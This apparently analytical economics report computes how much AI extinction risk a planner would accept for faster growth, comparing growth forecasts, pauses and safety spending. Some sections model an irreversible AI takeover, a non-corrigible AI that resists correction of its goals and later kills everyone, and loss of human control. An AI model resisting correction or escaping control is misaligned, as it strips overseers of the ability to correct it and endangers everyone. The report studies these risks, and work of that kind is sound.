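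A planner with log utility who can stop the AI at the best moment picks a one-in-three risk, a figure often misquoted as the most risk the planner would accept. The last few years before stopping are barely worth their danger, but the earlier years are worth much more than theirs, so stopping then is still much better than never using the AI. If the only choice were between 95 years of use and none, the same planner would be indifferent at a 61% risk.

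The 33% is also close to the one-time threshold of 35% for near-log utility and 10% growth, but this is a coincidence. The chosen risk falls to zero when h rises from 1% to 2%, while the one-time threshold doesn't depend on h. Jones presents the similarity as confirming the simple model, and the two models do agree that a planner with log utility tolerates large risks.

### Why faster growth can lower the chosen risk

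Faster growth always raises the acceptable risk in a one-time gamble, but not always when the planner controls how long the AI runs. The next table shows results for different growth rates, with the hazard fixed at 1% a year. Jones published only the 10% row, and the others are new calculations from his model.

| Growth with AI | Years of use, log | Risk chosen, log | Years of use, γ = 2 | Risk chosen, γ = 2 | Risk chosen, γ = 3 |
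|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 14 | 13% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 70 | 50% | 5.5 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 80 | 55% | 5.0 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 94 | 61% | 2.7 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

With γ = 2, the chosen risk peaks at 5.4% when growth is about 17%, then declines as growth rises further. Faster growth makes the planner aim for a higher level of consumption, but the economy also reaches that level sooner. At 10% growth, the target is 1.57 times today's consumption, which takes four and a half years to reach. At 100% growth, the target is 14 times today's consumption, but the economy reaches it in less than three years, so the risk has less time to build up. The planner is better off with faster growth and takes part of the benefit as lower risk.

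With log utility, faster growth raises the target in the same proportion as it speeds the economy toward it. The planner's total exposure, hT (the annual hazard times the years of use), equals 1 − vh/g, where v is the utility people have today and g is the growth rate. Exposure rises with growth but never reaches 1, so the chosen risk stays below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At very high growth, today's utility is negligible compared with the potential gain, which is proportional to the years of use. The planner then maximizes the years of use multiplied by the chance of surviving them. At a hazard of 1% a year, that product is largest after 100 years, when the chance of survival is 37%.

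Eighty years of 30% growth would multiply consumption by about 26 billion, so these log results extrapolate utility far beyond any evidence.

The chosen risk depends only on the ratio of the growth rate g to the hazard h, so halving h has the same effect as doubling g. Under log utility, an AI that is safer per year therefore leads to a higher total risk. At 10% growth, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the chosen risk from 33% to 50%, because the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40.

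### Growth after the AI stops

Jones's simple model assumes that consumption never grows without the AI, so all growth is attributed to the AI. Under this assumption, a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.33% a year for an AI that delivered only 2% growth, even though ordinary growth provides the same 2% without that risk.

Now suppose that consumption grows at the ordinary rate, g0, whenever the AI is off. Let V(c) be the discounted value of an ordinary future that starts from consumption c. The planner keeps the AI running as long as

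(g − g0) × c × V′(c) ≥ h × V(c)

The AI now gets credit only for growth above the ordinary rate, and extinction destroys a future that would have improved anyway. For log utility, the rule simplifies to stopping when

v(c) = (g − g0)/h − g0/r

In this version, growth and extinction risk come year by year instead of all at once. This timing alone doesn't change the result, because setting g0 to zero still gives Jones's rule.

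When AI growth is 10% and the hazard is 1%, adding 2% ordinary growth, with a 2% discount rate, cuts the log planner's period of use from 40 years to 10 and the total risk from 33% to 9.5%. Planners with γ of 2 or 3 no longer start the AI. At 30% AI growth, the log planner still runs it for 70 years, down from 80, while the planner with γ = 2 runs it for 2.4 years, down from 5 (all figures computed here).

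The discount rate no longer cancels out, and a lower one now makes even the log planner more cautious. At a 5% discount rate, this planner would run the AI for 16 years if it brought 10% growth and a 1% hazard, but at any rate below 1% would never start it. A temporary burst of AI growth raises consumption by the same percentage in every later year, whereas extinction also forfeits all the ordinary growth still to come, which matters more to a patient planner.

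### An AI that nobody can switch off

So far, the planner has been able to stop the AI when the danger is no longer worth it. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, in which case the hazard continues for as long as humanity does. The next table shows the highest annual hazard at which the planner would start the AI in each situation, using an ordinary growth rate of 2%, a 2% discount rate and v = 6. All the figures are new calculations.

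| Curvature | 10% growth, can stop | 10% growth, cannot stop | 30% growth, can stop | 30% growth, cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 1.14% | 0.75% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| γ = 2 | 0.62% | 0.10% | 2.2% | 0.13% |
| γ = 3 | 0.42% | 0.04% | 1.5% | 0.05% |

For γ = 2, being able to stop the AI raises the acceptable hazard sixfold at 10% growth and sixteenfold at 30%. This planner wants a short burst of growth and then safety. With no way to stop, the danger continues long after people have gained most of the benefit of extra consumption.

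The off switch also determines how much the growth rate matters. If the planner can stop, the highest hazard worth starting with is

r(g − g0) / {v × [r + (γ−1)g0] + g0}

which is proportional to the AI's extra growth. Going from 10% to 30% growth multiplies it by three and a half at every curvature. If the planner can't stop, the same increase in growth raises the acceptable hazard by only about a third for γ = 2.

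### Certain extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner consider an extreme case in which the AI brings fast growth and then, at a known date, kills everyone. They work out the earliest date for which the planner would still accept the AI. With a 3% discount rate, the dates in years after the takeover are:

| Growth with AI | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 228 | 404 |
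| 10% | 68 | 210 | 389 |
| 20% | 50 | 200 | 382 |
| 30% | 42 | 196 | 379 |
| 40% | 37 | 194 | 378 |

Raising growth from 5% to 40% brings the date forward by 60% with log utility, but by only 15% with γ = 1.5 and 6% with γ = 2.

Even these cautious planners would accept certain extinction if it came late enough, because they discount the future. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the value of a future in which utility is close to its limit. The highest one-time risk this planner would accept with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth is also 0.28%. The two figures match because, with bounded utility, losing the whole future with a small probability is about as bad as losing a small, distant part of it for certain. The earliest acceptable date for extinction is therefore roughly −log(δ*)/r, where δ* is the one-time threshold.

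The date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so comparing dates understates how far apart the two published calibrations are. With v = 6 and Growiec and Prettner's other inputs, the earliest dates at 30% growth would be 34 years for log utility, 63 for γ = 1.5 and 85 for γ = 2 (computed here). The discount rate has a much larger effect. At 0.2% instead of 3%, the earliest date for their planner with γ = 1.5 would be 3,567 years, and without discounting no finite date would be late enough.

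The planner also accepts a higher chance of extinction if it would come later. Growiec and Prettner suppose that a well-behaved AI may not be corrigible, meaning that it would resist having its goals corrected, and that this would cause extinction after 50 years. With γ = 1.5, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this, compared with 0.28% for immediate extinction. The log planner accepts even certain extinction after 50 years, because that is later than the 42 years in the table.

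### A hazard that grows with the economy

The danger could also increase as the economy expands. Growiec and Prettner suggest that growth could make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely, that pollutants could build up, or that people could lose their sense of purpose in an automated world. In earlier models by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, humans respond to rising danger by spending more on safety, which can eventually lower the hazard. Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI with fixed goals would not respond this way.

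In one version of the model, the hazard equals ε (epsilon) times the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. Extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth makes it happen sooner. The log planner still accepts a larger ε when growth is faster. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable ε rises from 0.0004 at 10% growth to 0.0009 at 30%.

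Even these small values imply a high chance of extinction. If consumption starts at 47,000 units, as the paper's other results imply, an ε of 0.0009 means a hazard of about 0.9% in the first year, rising by 0.026 percentage points a year. That gives about an 89% chance of extinction within a century. At 10% growth, the log planner's limit implies a 48% chance (both chances computed here).

For γ of 1.5 and 2, some hazard above zero must be acceptable, because with no hazard the planner would want the faster growth. Growiec and Prettner find no acceptable ε large enough for their numerical method to detect, and they summarize the result for γ = 1.5 as "never", which is slightly too strong. For γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the limit is an ε of about 0.000004, or a hazard of roughly 0.004% in the first year (computed here). Their method also fails to detect the limit for log utility at 5% growth,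 where recalculation gives an ε of about 0.0002.

In the other version, the hazard rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. With the paper's settings, the hazard starts at about 90% of that maximum, so it is close to the constant hazard of an AI that nobody can switch off. At a 3% discount rate, raising growth from 5% to 40% raises the highest maximum the planner would accept from 0.32% to 2.0% a year for log utility, and from 0.004% to 0.009% for γ = 1.5. For γ = 2, it never exceeds 0.00004%.

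As with one-time risks, the very low limits come mainly from the value of a year of life. If v is set to 6 and the paper's growth and discount rates are kept, a planner facing 30% growth would accept a permanent hazard of about 0.54% a year with γ = 1.5 and 0.25% with γ = 2 (computed here).

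## Which growth rate should be assumed, and what if the planner is unsure?

Every threshold so far assumes a particular growth rate with AI, but forecasters disagree widely about that rate. The lowest estimates are that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, while the highest are that the economy will grow by 30% a year or more.

### What forecasters expect

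The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) gives one of the lowest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he treats AI as a way of doing existing tasks more cheaply, so the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Using existing evidence on both, he finds that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the ten-year rise in GDP as 1.1–1.6%.

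The growth estimate is sensitive to the assumed cost saving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. In those experiments, each year of progress in the leading AI models cut the time needed for a task by 8%. With that result, the framework gives productivity growth of about 20% over a decade, 30 times Acemoglu's figure. This estimate assumes that automation stays profitable and that the mix of tasks in the economy doesn't change.

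Several estimates lie between these two. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs study in which widespread AI adoption raises global GDP by 7% over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes others. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will make American GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The OECD expects AI to raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points for ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

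Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year around 2030 and 2050. Typical forecasts from government agencies and the private sector are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3%.

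The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, lists the economists' reasons in a summary with the same title. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Populations are ageing, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

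Much faster growth requires machines to replace workers almost everywhere, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why. Today, extra machines are of limited use without people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, output could grow as fast as they multiplied. Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because ideas may keep getting harder to find and some experiments have to follow one another. Scarce natural resources would slow growth but need not stop it: in one version of the model, where land takes 5% of income, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold. (Trammell and Korinek revised the paper in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026.)

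Growiec and Prettner base their 20–30% on this kind of reasoning and assume that energy and other hardware will not hold growth back. They acknowledge that power grids, cooling or the limits of chip miniaturization could slow growth, and that fusion power or quantum computing could make it even faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a more extreme result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simulation they describe as simple, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

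Productivity statistics don't yet show which camp is right. In March 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. MIT puts the average since 1947 at about 2%. If AI had caused the whole difference of 0.2 percentage points and the difference lasted forever, the highest acceptable extinction risk would be 1.4% for log utility and 0.4% for γ = 2 (computed here). Data from the past few years are of little use for predicting the effects of machines that replace all labour, since no such machines exist.

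*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) attributes the spread of forecasts to different assumptions about how many tasks AI will cover, how quickly firms will adopt it and whether it will speed up innovation. Acemoglu and Davidson are largely forecasting the effects of different technologies.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

Most of the low and middle forecasts describe a one-off gain. AI makes existing work cheaper, people become somewhat richer than they would have been, and growth then returns to its usual rate. Aghion and Bunel estimate a boost of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, a figure Karger and colleagues also cite. They expect the boost to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas as well.

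A one-off gain in consumption justifies very little risk. Suppose AI raised consumption by 1% immediately and permanently, and growth was 2% a year with or without AI. The highest acceptable extinction risk would be 0.14% for log utility, 0.08% for γ = 2 and 0.05% for γ = 3 (computed here).

Mistaking a one-off gain for a permanent rise in growth makes the acceptable extinction risk look too high. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* represents Acemoglu's estimate as a total gain of 1.25% over ten years, which it converts to 0.12% a year. Adding 0.12 percentage points to growth forever would give a threshold of about 0.9% for log utility and 0.2% for γ = 2. If the extra growth stops after ten years, the thresholds are 0.16% and 0.08% (all computed here). To the log planner, ten years of extra growth is worth only 18% as much as permanent extra growth. With γ = 2 it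 is worth about a third as much, because later gains go to people who are already richer and so count for less.

The table converts the main forecasts into thresholds, using Jones's baseline values. Rows marked "ten years" assume that growth then returns to 2% and that people keep their gains. The survey asked about total GDP, which also grows with population, so the survey rows use the model's 2% plus the difference between the forecast and the 1.7% long-run baseline. All the figures are new calculations, except those for 30% growth, which appeared earlier.

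| Forecast | Extra growth lasts | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 1.25% in total | ten years | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Goldman Sachs, 7% in total | ten years | 0.87% | 0.41% | 0.25% |
| OECD upper estimate, 1.3 points a year | ten years | 1.7% | 0.77% | 0.46% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 20% in total | ten years | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.61% |
| Economists, all things considered | forever | 5.4% | 1.3% | 0.55% |
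| Economists, rapid scenario | forever | 11.4% | 2.3% | 0.98% |
| AI experts, rapid scenario | forever | 20.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 20–30% a year | forever | 56–67% | 5.9–6.3% | 2.2–2.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues, singularity after six years | forever | 100% | 5.7% | 1.8% |

The highest extinction risk the planner would accept rises about 400-fold for log utility, 80-fold for γ = 2 and nearly 50-fold for γ = 3 when assumed growth goes from the lowest forecast to 30%. Part of this increase comes from the growth rate and part from how long the growth lasts.

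The earlier example of 10% growth for 20 years, followed by 2%, helps separate the two. Its thresholds were 16% for log utility and 4.5% for γ = 2, compared with 36% and 4.9% for permanent 10% growth. A temporary surge is a one-off gain that arrives gradually, and this one leaves people about five times as rich as they would otherwise have been. If the fivefold gain came overnight, the thresholds would be 18.6% and 5.8% (computed here). A planner with γ = 2 would therefore prefer the immediate fivefold gain to permanent 10% growth, while a planner with log utility would much prefer the permanent growth.

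### When the growth starts and who receives it

The formula assumes that faster growth starts on the day the planner takes the risk, but the economists' examples of electricity and computers suggest a long delay. If the danger comes at the beginning but 30% growth starts only after 20 years, the threshold falls from 67% to 57% for log utility, from 6.3% to 2.9% for γ = 2 and from 2.3% to 0.7% for γ = 3 (computed here). With γ = 3, explosive growth that starts in 20 years justifies less risk than the economists' rapid scenario starting now. The delay lowers the threshold because ordinary growth will already have made people about 50% richer by then, and because the planner discounts the later gains.

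Delay also explains why the singularity in the last row of the table adds so little to the risk that planners with bounded utility would accept. The calculation keeps growth at 2% for the first six years, which is somewhat pessimistic because growth would probably speed up before a singularity. The six-year wait cuts the γ = 3 threshold from 2.6% to 1.8%, slightly less than the same planner would accept for 10% growth starting immediately.

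GDP forecasts also don't show how the extra income is distributed. Jones's planner uses average consumption, which treats everyone as sharing equally in growth. Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to push labour's share of income towards zero, and find that wages could rise or fall. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption, but half the population gets 30% growth while the other half stays at 2%. The threshold then falls from 67% to 50% for log utility, and from 6.3% to 3.3% for γ = 2 (computed here).

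### Averaging over uncertain growth

A planner who doesn't know which forecast is right can still calculate a threshold. They work out the value of the future under each growth rate, weight each value by the probability of that growth rate, and use the average as the value of the future with AI.

Suppose a planner gives even odds to 2.5% and 30% growth. Such odds are not far-fetched. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Suppose also, to begin with, that extinction is equally likely at either growth rate.

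For γ = 2, the steady utility introduced earlier is 6.56 with 2.5% growth and 6.94 with 30% growth, an average of 6.75. The ordinary future is worth 6.5, so the threshold is 1 − 6.5/6.75, or 3.7%. For log utility, the two futures are worth 7.25 and 21, which average 14.1. The ordinary future is worth 7, so the threshold is about 50%.

Two shortcuts can give badly wrong answers. The first is to average the growth rates, which gives 16.25%, and put that into the formula. For γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk then comes out at 5.7%, more than 50% above the correct answer. This happens because the benefit of faster growth levels off, so a certain 16.25% is better than an even chance of the two extremes. With log utility, the benefit doesn't level off and the shortcut works.

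The other shortcut is to average the thresholds. For log utility, the thresholds for 2.5% and 30% growth are 3.4% and 66.7%. Their average is 35%, well below the correct 50%. Each threshold is a share of a different future's value, and the future with 30% growth is worth almost three times as much as the one with 2.5%, so its threshold should get more weight. For γ = 2, the two futures have nearly equal value, so the average of the thresholds, 3.6%, is almost right.

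Even a small chance of explosive growth can greatly raise the extinction risk a planner would accept. If there is a 10% chance of 30% growth and growth is otherwise 2.5%, the log planner's threshold is 18.8%, compared with 3.4% when 2.5% growth is certain. For a planner with γ = 2, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 1.4%. The explosive case accounts for 86% of the log planner's expected gain and a little under half of the γ = 2 planner's (all computed here).

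More extreme forecasts are a problem for the log planner, who would accept any risk short of certain extinction for even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite consumption. A planner with γ = 2 avoids this problem, accepting an extinction risk of about 0.08% for a 1% chance of an immediate singularity with ordinary growth otherwise. That planner would accept roughly the same risk for a certain 1% rise in consumption.

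A planner with log utility should therefore use the average forecast from a survey rather than the median, and a few very high answers can dominate that average. Karger and colleagues report mainly medians. When they combine individual forecasts into a single distribution, they cap growth at 10% to stop outliers from distorting the spread, although some AI experts gave answers well above that. These are sensible ways to summarize a survey, but they leave out the upper tail, on which the log planner's decision mostly depends.

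### When growth and danger come together

The discussion so far has assumed that extinction is equally likely under slow and fast growth. Jones argues in his introduction that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same world where it could raise living standards the most. An AI that only does a little office work more cheaply probably can't do either.

Suppose all the risk lies in the explosive case. The planner gains just as much on average if nobody dies, but extinction now always destroys the most valuable future. The highest acceptable overall probability of extinction is

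(average value with AI − value without AI) / value of the explosive future

When the risk is the same in both cases, the denominator is the average value with AI. Replacing that average with the value of the explosive future lowers the threshold.

| Chance of 30% growth (otherwise 2.5%) | Curvature | Same risk in both cases | All the risk in the explosive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | γ = 1 (log) | 50.4% | 33.9% |
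| 50% | γ = 2 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 10% | γ = 1 (log) | 18.8% | 7.7% |
| 10% | γ = 2 | 1.42% | 1.35% |

With log utility, the correlation cuts the acceptable risk by a third when explosive growth has even odds, and by more than half when it is unlikely. With γ = 2, the correlation makes almost no difference. A future with 30% growth is then only about 6% more valuable than one with 2.5% growth, so extinction would destroy about the same value at either rate.

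These are overall probabilities. If explosive growth has a 50% chance and the risk arises only with it, a 3.6% overall risk means a 7.1% risk if explosive growth happens. If explosive growth has a 10% chance, the planner would accept a 13.5% risk if it happens, more than twice the 6.3% they would accept for 30% growth on its own. The planner accepts the higher risk only because the decision also brings a 90% chance of a modest gain with no danger.

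That bargain makes sense only if the planner must commit before learning which kind of AI it is. A planner who could find out first would take the modest gain in the safe case and, in the explosive case, refuse any risk above 6.3%. Learning about growth is therefore valuable even though the threshold for γ = 2 barely changes between 10% and 30% growth.

The correlation also affects which growth forecast to compare with an estimate of extinction risk. Acemoglu's forecast covers the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply over a decade. Comparing his threshold of 0.08% for γ = 2 with the chance that a superhuman AI kills everyone would weigh the benefits of one technology against the dangers of another. The relevant growth rate is the one expected if AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous and humanity survives.

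Experts don't agree on that rate either. Karger and colleagues find that disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve. In the table of forecasts, the economists' rapid scenario and Growiec and Prettner's 30% forecast both involve machines that outperform people at most or all kinds of work. The highest extinction risks the planner would accept under these two forecasts are, respectively, 2.3% and 6.3% for γ = 2, and 11% and 67% for log utility.

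The survey figures may also be slightly too low for this purpose. Some economists mentioned existential risk, war and social collapse as factors that could affect GDP growth in the rapid scenario. The planner's formula already includes extinction risk separately, so the growth rate used in it should be the rate if people survive. If respondents lowered their forecasts to allow for a catastrophe, using those forecasts would count the same danger twice.

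## Does a risk below the threshold justify going ahead?

An extinction risk below the threshold means only that using the AI now is better than never using it. The planner might do better still by waiting until the AI is safer or paying for research to make it safer.

Suppose AI would bring 10% growth, and the one-time extinction risk is 4% today but would fall to 1% after ten years of safety research. During the wait, consumption grows at the ordinary 2%. The table gives new calculations of the total discounted wellbeing from each choice, using Jones's baseline values.

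| Curvature | Never use it | Use it now, 4% risk | Wait ten years, 1% risk | Highest risk today at which using it now beats waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 350 | 528 | 509 | 7.4% |
| γ = 2 | 325 | 328 | 333 | 2.4% |
| γ = 3 | 316.7 | 309.8 | 317.3 | 1.7% |

For the planner with γ = 2, a 4% risk is below the 4.9% threshold, so using the AI now is better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better than either. The planner with γ = 3 would refuse the AI today but use it in ten years. The log planner would use it now, because losing ten years of fast growth is worse than the extra three percentage points of risk. But even this planner would wait if today's risk were above 7.4%, which is far below their 36.4% threshold.

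A small reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify a year's delay, even when the AI would bring 30% growth. The delay must lower the risk by at least about 1.3 percentage points with log utility, 0.25 points with γ = 2 and 0.14 points with γ = 3 (computed here).

Waiting can also be better when the AI gets no safer, provided the planner learns how risky it is. Suppose the 4% risk reflects an even chance that the AI is harmless or carries an 8% risk, and five years of testing would reveal which. For a planner with γ = 2, waiting and then using the AI only if it is harmless is worth 332, compared with 328 for going ahead now (computed here). Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related result in 2024, which Jones summarizes as showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

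### How long should a planner wait?

An online extension of Jones's model lets the planner pause before switching on an AI that carries a yearly extinction hazard, and the hazard falls during the pause. The author first reported that pausing made sense only if safety improved quickly and the planner had either low curvature or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he posted a correction saying that his code had returned local optima instead of the best overall choice. With the new version, he found worthwhile pauses that he had originally missed.

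This report's calculations with Jones's baseline values support longer pauses. If an AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual hazard, and the hazard falls by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause with γ = 2 is about 14 years, which raises the AI's net benefit by 80%. With log utility, the best pause is between 18 and 19 years. A short pause is worthwhile only if the hazard falls by more than about 4% for each year of waiting with γ = 2, or about 2% with log utility.

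Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left, so about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by more than roughly that proportion. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine and a half years, and the remaining risk at launch is 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is three or four months, and if it starts at 5%, the best choice is not to wait (computed here from his assumptions). These people accept far more risk than Jones's planner does for growth, because success would give them the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's main case.

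Discounting usually lengthens the wait in this model because it reduces the value of those extra centuries. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay from a starting risk of 20% rises to about two and a half years (also computed here). Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon makes the AI safe enough and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless.

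Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the AI's danger against the background hazard, the risk that something else destroys humanity first. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% a year and the AI's risk falls by 10% a year, the launch should come when the AI's risk reaches about 1%. A hazard of 0.5% a year would raise this threshold to nearly 5% (both thresholds were calculated for this report). Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and he warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

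The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks, because researchers can then study the real system. He expects progress to slow after some months or a year, once the easiest problems are solved. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he recommends a rule that bases the launch on their results instead of a fixed date.

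Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or computing power might pile up and cause a dangerous surge when the pause ends. Even so, Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, accuses Bostrom of arguing for "AI accelerationism", which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that judging the best timing, all things considered, would require including other important factors. In particular, he leaves out the interests of future generations, who would lose most from extinction and least from a delay.

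### Will the risk fall in time?

All these calculations assume a rate at which safety research reduces the danger, but nobody has measured that rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise without knowing it. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and to limit the delay so that a rival doesn't catch up. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not mean extinction.

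Gan takes most of the numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so development can take at most 30 months.

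Without safety research, the danger from just operating the final AI would be about 57 times the monthly cap. Reducing it to the cap would take almost six halvings. If safety research works as well as the scenario assumes and gets all the lab's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months would not be enough, and no policy could keep both promises.

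Gan proposes spending the first year entirely on safety research and then resuming development. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab can then match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put almost all the rest into safety. This plan fulfills both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

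A planner with γ = 2 would accept at most a 6.3% extinction risk for 30% growth, so an 8% risk would still be too high if every catastrophe meant extinction. If research were as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan would leave a 2% risk, which even a planner with γ = 3 would accept.

Gan also tests Bostrom's argument for pausing later. If safety research triples in productivity as AI advances, and half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless, the best time to start a one-year pause is just after month nine. That leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge is lost, pausing immediately is best. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development raises the risk, because people live longer with each dangerous model.

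### Spending to reduce the risk

Society could pay to make AI safer instead of delaying it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much spending on safety is worthwhile. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years and then faces a one-time extinction risk. More spending on safety lowers that risk, but with diminishing returns.

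In the baseline, the risk without spending is 1%, and research can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones sets γ at 2 and uses the same $10 million value of life as before, which equals about 180 years of consumption. He gives no weight to future generations.

In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If research can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the share to 29.5%.

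Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. In 65% of the simulations, it is best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it is best to spend nothing. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most cases, even without valuing future generations.

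These shares appear to be too high. Ten years at 15.8% would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption. By Jones's valuation, removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about 0.4 years (computed here). The formula seems to count ten years of protection but only one year of lost consumption.

If all ten years of costs count, spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile in the baseline only if the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The recommended spending is zero at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, only about 15% of the combinations justify any spending, but about half do if starting risks go up to 10%. The case for spending at least 1% of GDP therefore depends on a risk closer to the survey estimates than to Jones's baseline, or on giving weight to future generations. Counting one future generation,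 as Jones does, justifies spending 2.7% of GDP even at a 1% risk. All these results are this report's own calculations.

Spending to reduce the risk can still be worthwhile when the risk is below the threshold. A planner with γ = 2 would accept a 4% risk in exchange for 10% growth, but would also be willing to pay to reduce that risk.

### How the thresholds compare with estimates of the risk

Published estimates of AI risk range from a few per cent to well over half, and they don't all measure the same thing. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answers to questions with no end date were 5% and 10%, and the averages were above 10%. Gan cites a 2022 forecast by Samotsvety Forecasting, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The AI Futures Project estimates a 75% chance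 of loss of control during an 18-month sprint, or about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

The table shows the highest curvature, γ, at which a planner would accept each probability as a one-time extinction risk. The calculations are new and use Jones's baseline values. The probability in the first row is an assumption from his spending paper, not a forecast.

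| Estimate | Probability | 3% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's assumption, next decade or so | 1% | 2.44 | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| AI researchers, lower median | 5% | 1.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| AI researchers, higher median | 10% | 0.83 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| Samotsvety, takeover by 2100 | 25% | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| AI Futures Project, with outside assessors | 40% | 0.47 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
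| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

All the planners Jones considers would accept a 1% risk for growth of 10% or more. The researchers' medians are 5% and 10%. As calculated earlier, a planner with γ = 2 needs slightly more than 10% growth to accept a 5% risk and refuses a 10% risk at any growth rate. A log planner would accept a 25% risk for growth of about 7%, but would need 44% growth to accept a 75% risk (both computed here).

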